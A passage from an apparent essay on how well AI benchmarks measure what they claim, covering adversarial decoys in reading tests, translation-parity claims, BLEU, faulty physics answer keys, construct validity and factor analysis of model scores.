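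Similar comparisons became routine on other language tests. The human entry on GLUE had fallen to 23rd place by the time of *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which found many inconsistencies in how such benchmarks were built. Human baselines are still poorly reported. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks that combine pictures and language, and found that 49 give a human baseline, but only one gives the amount of time people had, and only one gives the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, calls for developers to state how many people took a test, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Without such details, readers can't tell whether a model beat experts or hurried volunteers.

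### Questions without passages, and passages with decoys

A reading test should be impossible to pass without reading. Kaushik and Lipton checked this in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018) by training models on damaged versions of five datasets. One version paired each passage with a random question, and another replaced most of the passage with gibberish and scattered the possible answers through it.

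On some reading tests, models answered many questions correctly with part of the input missing. On one of the 20 artificial tasks in bAbI, a model scored 91 percent without the passage and 93 percent with it. On 14 of the 20, a model that saw the passage but not the question got more than half the answers right. In a test built from children's books, each question comes with 20 sentences of story, but on some question types models did about as well with only the last sentence.

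A strong model scored 79.1 F1 on SQuAD with both the passage and the question, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question, so it needed both. Kaushik and Lipton call the dataset "unusually carefully-designed". But a model may not need to understand the passage or the question very well. Rajpurkar and colleagues' simple statistical model, which relied heavily on matching words, chose the sentence containing the answer 79.3 percent of the time. In their sample of 192 questions, only 13.6 percent required combining information from several sentences.

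Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether models were doing much more than matching words. They took a paragraph and added a final sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A leading model changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

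They produced these decoys in four steps:

1. A program changes key words in the question, for example replacing "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as another person's name.
3. It turns the changed question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and other crowdworkers discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

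Step 4 leaves up to five versions of each decoy, and the main test uses whichever one lowers the model's score most. On this test, average F1 for 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a version picked at random, it fell to 46.6. Part of the difference arises because trying several versions raises the chance that one works. If each of five decoys independently had a 20 percent chance of fooling a model, at least one would succeed 67 percent of the time. The random-pick test is therefore the fairer measure of how easily a single decoy fools a model. Human F1 on that test fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

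The decoys also changed the ranking. A version of BiDAF that combined several networks scored 80.0 on the original questions, and the Dynamic Chunk Reader scored 69.3. On the main test with decoys, BiDAF fell to 34.2, below the Dynamic Chunk Reader at 37.8. Some gains on SQuAD's leaderboard therefore depended on the absence of misleading sentences.

Training on decoys helps, at least against the same kind of decoy. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained a model partly on decoy examples. The model had 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and reached 89.9 percent exact match on Jia and Liang's decoy test and 90.7 percent on ordinary SQuAD. But a model can also learn to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph. When Jia and Liang retrained one model on their decoys, then moved the decoys from the end of the paragraph to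 the start and changed the fake answers, the model did almost as badly as it had before retraining.

Large language models are harder to fool, even without special training. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, adding whole fake paragraphs that supported a wrong answer. Its F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. These decoys were much more elaborate than Jia and Liang's, yet the drop was much smaller. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this estimate applies to 2024, not to the leading models of 2026.

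None of these numbers predicts how often a model will fail in use. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain sentences designed to mislead, but contracts and medical records often contain several similar names, dates and amounts, so near-misses may be common there. To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to count such passages in the documents people give to models.

### The claim of parity in translation

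In March 2018 Microsoft said its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) reports the test, which used about 2,000 sentences from WMT's 2017 round. Bilingual crowdworkers rated the translations one sentence at a time, from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings for the system and for a human translation. Under that definition, careless raters make parity easier to reach, because noise in the ratings hides real differences.

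Two other groups re-evaluated the same translations within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), asked professional translators to compare the machine's version with the human one. When judging how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, the translators preferred the machine's version in 50 percent of cases and the human one in 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version by 52 percent to 37. Some mistakes are visible only in context. For instance, the system gave the same app different names in different sentences, and each sentence could look acceptable alone.

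Toral and colleagues reported in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) that about half of the Chinese texts were English articles that WMT's organisers had paid to have translated. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the first language, so it is easier to translate back into English. On these texts, they found no significant difference between the machine and human translations, but on articles originally written in Chinese, the human translation was clearly better. Professional translators also saw a wider gap than other raters did.

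The original measurement may have been right, since Läubli and colleagues also found that translators judging isolated sentences had no significant preference between human and machine translations on meaning. But describing that result as parity in translating news was a mistake, because people read news as whole articles. WMT's organisers have since switched to texts written in the source language and to judging sentences in context.

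### Why BLEU fails on good systems

BLEU, which scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, tends to become less reliable as translations improve. It penalises differences from the reference whether they are mistakes or just different word choices. Suppose each mistake per sentence lowers a system's score by ten points, and its choice of words can move the score two points either way. If one system makes three mistakes per sentence and another makes one, they are 20 points apart, too far for wording to reverse their order. If they make 0.3 and 0.2 mistakes per sentence, they are only one point apart, and wording can easily reverse it.

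*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) reports that in NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, human judges ranked one entry first and BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had edited that entry's output, which made it read better but moved it away from the reference wording. For years, BLEU appeared to agree well with human judges overall, partly because comparisons included some very weak systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that removing such outliers can greatly reduce that agreement.

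Such checks work only if the human judgments are good. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators read whole documents from WMT's 2020 round and mark every error. A minor error adds one penalty point and a major one adds five. For English–German, the best human translation averaged about 0.8 points per sentence and the best machine translation about 2.0. For Chinese–English, the figures were about 3.4 and 5.0.

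WMT's own raters, many of them crowdworkers, had placed some machine systems ahead of human translations that year, but the experts' ranking was quite different. Freitag and colleagues also found that the best automatic metrics, which use neural networks to compare meanings, agreed with the experts better than the crowdworkers did, so a cheap human evaluation can be worse than a good automatic one.

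WMT's reports have drawn the same conclusions. The 2022 report on metrics has "Stop Using BLEU" in its title, and the 2025 report on translation is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". For the 2025 round, the organisers chose difficult texts, gave systems whole documents and had professionals mark the errors. Replacing BLEU with a newer metric would not have been enough, because Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics but lost that place once people judged the output.

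### When the answer key is wrong and the model is right

Scores on hard tests with faulty answer keys can now be far too low. Critics of benchmarks usually worry that scores are too high. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies and lists contamination and gaming among the problems.

If a share $e$ of the official answers is wrong and a model truly solves a share $a$ of the problems, its measured accuracy is about

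$$a(1-e)$$

because a correct solution doesn't match a wrong key. Suppose 5 percent of the key is wrong. A model that solves 60 percent of the problems scores 57, so only three of its 43 lost points are the key's fault. A model that solves 99 percent scores about 94, and the key is to blame for five of its six lost points.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six physics benchmarks. On the three built from public exercises, the physicists reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently failed in every attempt. They attributed only four of these failures to the model. In the others, the question or official answer was faulty or the marking program had rejected a correct answer. For example, one program rejected $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key gave the same quantity as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

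The other three benchmarks consist of original questions written by experts. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's average scores on them and the number of correct answers those scores imply.

| Benchmark | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% of 202 (about 96 right) | 78.7% of 116 (about 91 right) |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 61.0% of 50 (about 31 right) | 87.2% of 49 (about 43 right) |
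| CritPt (research-level problems) | 32.3% of 70 (about 23 right) | 87.5% of 54 (about 47 right) |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the model got no more questions right after the audit, but its score rose because the set shrank by 86 questions. Ansari and colleagues looked for faults only among questions the model had apparently failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise its score. They did not check the answers marked correct for lucky guesses or for wrong keys that the model happened to match. The rise on CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because they repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. On CritPt they had no access to the official answers and worked out their own, so that result depends on their physics being right.

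Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these flaws in *TheoPhysEval* by asking physicists for 50 new problems with unpublished answers. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the setting, for example from five dimensions to four. A leading expert would typically need a day or less to solve such a problem. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.30. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five systems solved 21.

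Astra's score was lower at first because it appeared to have failed several other problems. When Chandra and colleagues took these back to the contributors, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. The one problem Astra did fail asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the wording, and no other system solved it.

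As in the other physics audit, checking answer keys only where a strong model disagrees with them misses some errors. If Astra and a contributor had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed. Shared mistakes are less likely here than on an exam copied from the web, because the answers were unpublished, but some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. Each system was also tested only once, so Astra's three-problem lead over Opus could be luck, though its 28-problem lead over the weakest system is too large to be.

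The test rewards carrying out a well-defined calculation, and the audit is strong evidence that Astra can do that. A physicist first has to find a question worth asking and turn it into something calculable, and change course if it proves too hard. Chandra and colleagues have the impression that current systems are much weaker at this, but say they can't quantify it.

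## The argument from measurement theory

A test can have a fully correct answer key and still measure something narrower than its name suggests. Calling GPT-6 Astra's score on physics calculations a measure of ability in physics would therefore require a further argument. Psychologists have long had to make such arguments because they test for attributes, like intelligence and anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. Some critics of AI benchmarks have borrowed psychologists' measurement theory and concluded that no dataset can represent a general ability.

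### How psychologists defend a test

Psychologists call an attribute of this kind a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users claim it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to establish it, using an imaginary test called X. Students' scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when somebody tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the psychologist only wants to predict sweaty palms, the correlation is enough. But if the psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations of the correlation become relevant, such as the possibility that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students mind failing more.

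Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. Scores on X correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. The whole pattern, rather than any single result, makes the anxiety interpretation credible, because a theory of anxiety predicts both where correlations should appear and where they should be absent.

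Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, adds that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out part of the construct, or because the scores also depend on something else. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. A reading test gives pupils marks that are too high if they already know the passage, and contamination raises language models' scores in essentially the same way. But the difficult prose in the history exam is not a flaw if an employer uses the exam to predict success in a job that requires both history and reading.

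### A task and its dataset

A similar gap exists between a task and the data that researchers collect for it. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, distinguishes a task's description, such as "describe this image" (an intensional definition), from a dataset of inputs and correct outputs (an extensional definition). A dataset of only giraffe photographs with accurate captions would be a poor example of image description, though a good one of giraffe description. Checking the captions one by one would not reveal the problem, because each is correct.

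Sometimes a dataset doesn't require the ability it is described as testing. Models answered the reading questions without the passage, and models without access to the images soon got competitive scores on a popular visual question-answering dataset from 2015.

Schlangen also spells out the usual argument from a task to progress on language. Doing task $T$ requires a set of capabilities, $C_T$. If competent speakers use these capabilities too, they form part of the larger set $C_L$ that makes up language ability:

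$$C_T \subseteq C_L$$

A model that masters $T$ would then have acquired part of what it takes to use language. For this to work, the task must require those capabilities, and somebody must be able to describe them without referring to the task, because every test trivially requires the ability to pass it. What the model has learned must also carry over to other tasks that need the same capabilities. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) extends these conditions to machine learning beyond language.

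Schlangen finds that in practice researchers say very little about how their tasks connect to capabilities, though they introduce many tasks. *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), a longer version of the same argument, reports 101 search hits for "introduce new task" in one year's papers from two conferences.

### The case against general benchmarks

In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, and said that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues cite the announcement as an example of how companies misuse general benchmarks. Their argument has roughly this form:

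1. A general ability, such as understanding language, is open-ended.
2. A benchmark is finite and specific. It has a fixed set of questions, from particular sources, in a few formats.
3. Its creators chose the tasks for convenience, not from a theory of the ability.
4. Success on the benchmark therefore doesn't show progress in the general ability.

They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

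ImageNet is one of the two main cases Raji and colleagues discuss. Its categories come from WordNet, which linguists had developed for another purpose, and range from breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach". The photographs are also less universal than the categories suggest. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2011 release that traced 45 percent of the images to the United States and about 1 percent to China. Another study found that Hindi search terms would have produced very different pictures of weddings and spices.

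Their other case is GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it from nine existing datasets, which test whether a model can tell, for example, if a sentence is grammatical, if a film review is positive or if one sentence follows from another. They used existing datasets because researchers already regarded them as "challenging and interesting".

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) chose the new tasks in *SuperGLUE* from about 30 proposals submitted after a public call. Raji and colleagues mistakenly attribute this process to GLUE. Wang and colleagues rejected many proposals because of restrictive licences, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. They tried out the remaining tasks on people and on a baseline model, and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the model. They combined the tasks that were left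 with the two hardest from GLUE.

"Convenience" is a slightly harsh description of this process, since each task also had to test understanding of English texts or reasoning about them. It fits the collection as a whole better, because the process included no check of which parts of language understanding the eight tasks covered together.

The scoring was just as pragmatic. GLUE's overall score is a plain average of its nine tasks, although one of them, on what a pronoun refers to, has 146 test questions and another has about 391,000. Early models did no better on the pronoun task than a program that always gives the more common answer, which gets 65.1 percent. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training examples, and accuracy rose to 90.4 percent. That gain adds 2.8 points to the nine-task average, more than the 1.3 points by which the best model led people on GLUE in July 2019.

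### How much each premise proves

The first premise is plausible, though more so for some abilities than others. Raji and colleagues themselves describe knowledge of a language as relatively self-contained and knowledge of the world as open-ended. A benchmark for English grammar is therefore more likely to cover its subject than one for general understanding.

The second premise proves little by itself, because every exam samples from a larger domain. Suppose a teacher draws 100 words at random from a dictionary of 50,000, and a pupil spells 80 correctly. The pupil can probably spell between 72 and 88 percent of the whole dictionary. The test is finite and specific, but it supports a claim about the 49,900 words that were not on it. Cronbach and Meehl call this content validity, which a tester establishes by defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically.

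The spelling test works because the teacher has a complete list of words and draws from it at random. Nobody has a list of everything that counts as reasoning or understanding, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise, about how the creators chose the items.

On this point ImageNet is better than Raji and colleagues suggest. The organisers drew the first 1,000 categories largely at random, so before they added the extra dog categories, the contest was a reasonable sample of ImageNet's usable categories. But a list of English nouns doesn't cover everything people can do by sight, such as recognising a friend or noticing that a shelf is about to fall. Freiesleben and Zezulka defend WordNet as a "widely accepted ontological basis" for the categories. It may well be a good account of how English nouns are grouped, but that doesn't make it a theory of vision.

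GLUE provides some of the best evidence that the choice of items matters. It includes a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, written to cover linguistic phenomena such as double negation and words like "all" and "some". These examples don't count towards the score. In 2019, when models had passed the human score on the main tasks, they scored only 0.42 on the diagnostic set, compared with 0.80 for people. On this scale, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

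The two human scores are not quite comparable, because language researchers took the diagnostic test and non-experts took the main one. The diagnostic examples were also picked to highlight difficulties, so the gap doesn't measure how often models would go wrong on ordinary text. Even so, models looked very different on questions chosen from a list of phenomena than on questions chosen because datasets already existed. Raji and colleagues complain that GLUE neglects negation, which is true of the headline score but not of the diagnostic set.

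If a benchmark's creators chose its items for convenience, a high score alone doesn't show progress in the general ability, but other evidence might. A weak argument that a model has an ability also doesn't show that the model lacks it.

### Prediction and ranking without a theory

One reply is that people can justify using a test by what it predicts. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who does not care whether workers can arrange blocks but finds that a block test predicts something that matters on the job. Psychologists first took Alfred Binet's intelligence scale seriously because it agreed with teachers' judgments of their pupils, but they later trusted the scale more than the teachers.

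People accepted mercury thermometers as a measure of heat because their readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch. The thermometers were also more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading. Physicists later worked out the theory that explains this. A benchmark assembled for convenience could earn trust in the same way if its scores reliably predicted results that people care about.

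Evidence that a test predicts performance covers only the kinds of cases that were studied. If a company finds that a coding test predicts success on short scripts, it can't assume that the test also predicts success on large programs. Cronbach and Meehl say that people who use tests in practice need constructs because they often have to make predictions about situations that nobody has studied.

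Evidence from people may not apply to models either. Somebody who passes a medical exam has usually spent years with patients, so passing is a good sign of skills the exam doesn't test. A model that passes has no such history. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise warn against simply giving models tests designed for humans.

Another reply draws on the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt argues that benchmarks matter mainly for their rankings. Ranking models requires much less than measuring an ability, because the scores from a convenience sample can all be wrong and still put the models in the right order.

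Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and using it as a certificate, which certifies a level of ability. According to the paper, the two sides argue about different things because researchers who defend benchmarks are mostly defending the first use, while critics are attacking the second.

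This resolves a good part of the disagreement, but it doesn't support Microsoft's claim about SuperGLUE. Comparing a model with people and calling the result a step towards general AI requires a certificate. A ranking also doesn't show what the better model is better at. Models could keep their ImageNet order on a dozen other collections of web photographs because the same narrow skill raises scores on all of them.

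### What each inference needs, on ImageNet

Freiesleben and Zezulka start from the intended inference. They write $M(F)$ for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ for the additional assumptions and $I$ for the inference:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The scores support the inference only together with its assumptions. Their procedure is to state the inference, list its assumptions, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They apply it to the claim that lower error rates on ImageNet mean lower error rates in image classification generally. The table summarises this case, and its last row covers practical decisions, which they discuss separately.

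| Inference from ImageNet to | Assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same source | The test data are independent of the models, randomly drawn and numerous enough | About 100 images per category are enough; years of reuse threaten independence |
| Other image datasets | Results hold on related data and under other metrics | Rankings mostly hold; scores drop sharply |
| Image classification as a task | The categories, pictures and metric represent the task | Broad categories, but one label per image and a lenient top-5 rule |
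| A decision, such as which model to use | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful side effects | Depends on the use, so the benchmark can't settle it |

Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the claim for rankings but not for error rates. Under their own procedure, they should probably limit even the claim about rankings to photographs like those on the web. They don't discuss the study by Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in which networks that scored higher on ImageNet did little or no better on several medical, farming and satellite tasks.

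Drawing conclusions from low scores also requires assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka's other example is a 2017 contest in which 160 teams used surveys of 4,242 families to try to predict outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for any outcome was 0.23. This would show that lives are unpredictable only if the teams had tried enough kinds of model, had enough data and knew the relevant facts about each family.

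Later interviews revealed some factors that the survey had not recorded. One girl, for example, got better grades than predicted because she had strong support from outside her immediate family. Anyone who concludes from AI models' failure on a benchmark that they can't do something has to rule out similar explanations, including the faulty answer keys that physicists found.

### What the creators of 445 benchmarks report

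In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often creators of language-model benchmarks provide this kind of support. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

| What the paper or benchmark does | Share of the 445 |
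|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8 percent of the definitions contested, so only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. The figure for reuse is uncertain because a later passage gives 38.2 percent for old benchmarks and human exams combined, which is lower than the results section's figure for old benchmarks alone.

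Reusing a test as a benchmark can carry over features that made sense for the original test-takers. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well the model handles larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that had two expert reviewers, the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a definition is contested is presumably one of the harder things to judge. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some that appear in product launches.

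The reviewers recorded what papers reported but did not test whether the benchmarks were valid. How well a paper justifies its benchmark doesn't establish whether the benchmark is good. Bean and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they say, in a web summary of the review, that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". A benchmark can also be useful when the definition of what it measures is contested, as thermometers were useful before anyone had a good theory of heat.

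The 16.0 percent figure is more worrying, because a small lead can be due to chance whatever the test measures.

### What would show that a score measures reasoning

Suppose a developer reports that its new model solves 63 percent of a set of Olympiad problems, up from 42 percent for the old one, and calls this an improvement in reasoning. Each problem requires some background knowledge as well as reasoning. Let $k$ be the chance that a model knows the necessary facts and $r$ the chance that it reasons correctly once it has them. If the two are independent, the expected score is

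$$k \times r$$

If the old model has $k = 0.6$ and $r = 0.7$, it scores 42 percent. If the new model has $k = 0.9$ and the same $r$, it scores 63 percent, an increase of half with no improvement in reasoning. The developer could detect this by testing the facts separately and dividing each model's benchmark score by its score on the facts, which gives 70 percent for both models. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of check, although they admit that knowledge and reasoning can be hard to separate, especially in questions about common sense.

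Knowledge is only one of the rival explanations. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) uses the same step, from Olympiad problems to reasoning, to illustrate different kinds of validity. Taken together with the conditions from Schlangen, Bean, and Freiesleben and their colleagues, it suggests that the developer would have to show the following:

1. There is a definition of reasoning that doesn't refer to the test and says what doesn't count, such as repeating a memorised solution.
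2. The problems cover the kinds of reasoning in that definition. Olympiad problems cover mathematical proof much better than, say, weighing conflicting witnesses.
3. The gain remains on new and reworded problems, and knowledge, answer format and extra attempts don't explain it.
4. Scores predict results on quite different tasks that require reasoning, and predict them better than they predict results on tasks that mainly require recall.
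5. The gain is larger than chance would produce.

The fourth item corresponds to the pattern of correlations in the anxiety example, and it is probably the hardest to establish. If scores on every test rise together, the cause could be a general improvement in reasoning or more training data on everything. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that claims about a hidden ability need a theory of how it relates to other abilities, and that psychologists have found such theories difficult to develop even for people, after decades of work. Messick thinks the most revealing evidence may come from studying how test-takers reach their answers, for example by asking them to think aloud. A model can also write out its steps, but these are not always a reliable record of how it reached the answer.

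A developer who can't show all this can still make a narrower claim. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a test of primary-school arithmetic, to be generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about its creators' references to logical reasoning. A developer needs little more than new questions and a reliable answer key to show that a model solves 95 percent of new problems of this kind. That may be more useful than a broader claim to someone who has such problems to solve.

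## Statistics across many benchmarks

Some evidence for a broader claim doesn't require a definition of reasoning. If many tests draw on one general ability, a model that beats another on one test should usually beat it on the rest. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation is even stronger among language models, but a general ability is only one of several possible reasons.

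### Four models and three tests

Suppose four models take three tests, with these made-up results:

| Model | Reading | Arithmetic | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 55 | 45 | 48.3 |
| B | 55 | 45 | 55 | 51.7 |
| C | 65 | 75 | 75 | 71.7 |
| D | 75 | 65 | 65 | 68.3 |

The average score on each test is 60. To calculate the correlation between two tests, write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for how far model $i$ is above or below that average on each:

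$$r = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The differences are −15, −5, 5 and 15 for reading, and −5, −15, 15 and 5 for arithmetic. Each of the four products is 75, so the numerator is 300. The squares add up to 500 for each test, so the correlation is 0.6. Coding has a correlation of 0.8 with both other tests.

Factor analysis asks whether one hidden number per model, $g_i$, could account for such correlations. It treats model $i$'s standardised score on test $j$ as

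$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on the common factor and $e_{ij}$ is whatever the factor doesn't explain. Principal component analysis, a simpler relative, looks for the weighted average of the tests that captures the most variation between models. In the example it weights the tests almost equally and captures 82 percent. Some of that is automatic, since the first of three components would capture a third of the variation even if the tests were unrelated.

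Suppose A and B are small models from 2022, and C and D are large ones from 2025. The large models average 20 points more than the small ones on every test. But within each pair, the model with the higher reading score has the lower arithmetic score, and if we subtract the 20-point gap, coding scores don't correlate with either. The common factor in this table comes entirely from the difference between the two generations.

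### One factor or several

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

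The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the 12 tests draw their questions from one benchmark, MMLU. Three of these nine, on ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they hardly count as separate tests. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section. Ilić and Gignac had expected four distinct abilities, but that model didn't fit the data. Their final model had the general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading, and they acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor.

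*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors that together account for 82 percent of the variance in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The paper interprets them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). But the statistical fit was poor, with an index of 0.70 where researchers usually want at least 0.95, and 17 of the 29 models came from just two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

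The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, while no other model scored above 1.1. If two models score far higher than the rest on a group of tasks, those tasks will correlate across the whole sample even if they have little else in common. A second analysis with a method better suited to small samples found nearly the same factors, but it used the same 29 models.

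*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that fewer factors were enough. Across eight benchmarks and 77 models, one component captured nearly 80 percent of the variation and three captured about 97 percent. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicting results like these to studies that use too narrow a range of tests. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors are positively correlated, so a general factor could underlie them.

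### Is the common factor just size?

Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, such as the sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the first component rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. Families differ in how much they gain from the same amount of computing power.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the factors in such studies are often little more than proxies for model size. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, who have nothing like a parameter count that predicts their scores so well. Kearns instead proposes a statistical model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. On data from Hugging Face's leaderboard, this statistical model removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on new tests better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

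Size can't be the whole explanation, however. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between the number of parameters and the general factor was 0.54, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for only about 29 percent of the variation in that factor. A link with size also doesn't rule out a general ability. Larger models may do better on everything because size improves one ability that every test requires, or because they have room for more separate skills.

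A common factor can be useful for forecasting in either case. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They based the predictions on weaker models' results on simple benchmarks that included no agent tasks. They found that programming skill mattered most, so the predictions relied on more than one general number.

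### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models are tested on all the same benchmarks, because developers stop using old ones once they are saturated. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by assuming a single scale of ability. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. If several models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and Epoch can then compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with one tested only on the new.

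As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the published scores, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

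WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with 150 points, the exponent on WeirdML is −0.08 × 4.6, or −0.368, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.692), or 59 percent. The table also gives expected scores for stronger models.

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% |
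| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI clearly separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty but barely separates the last two models, so comparing them requires WeirdML and harder tests. Because the scale's two reference points are arbitrary, a model with 174 points isn't 16 percent more able than one with 150.

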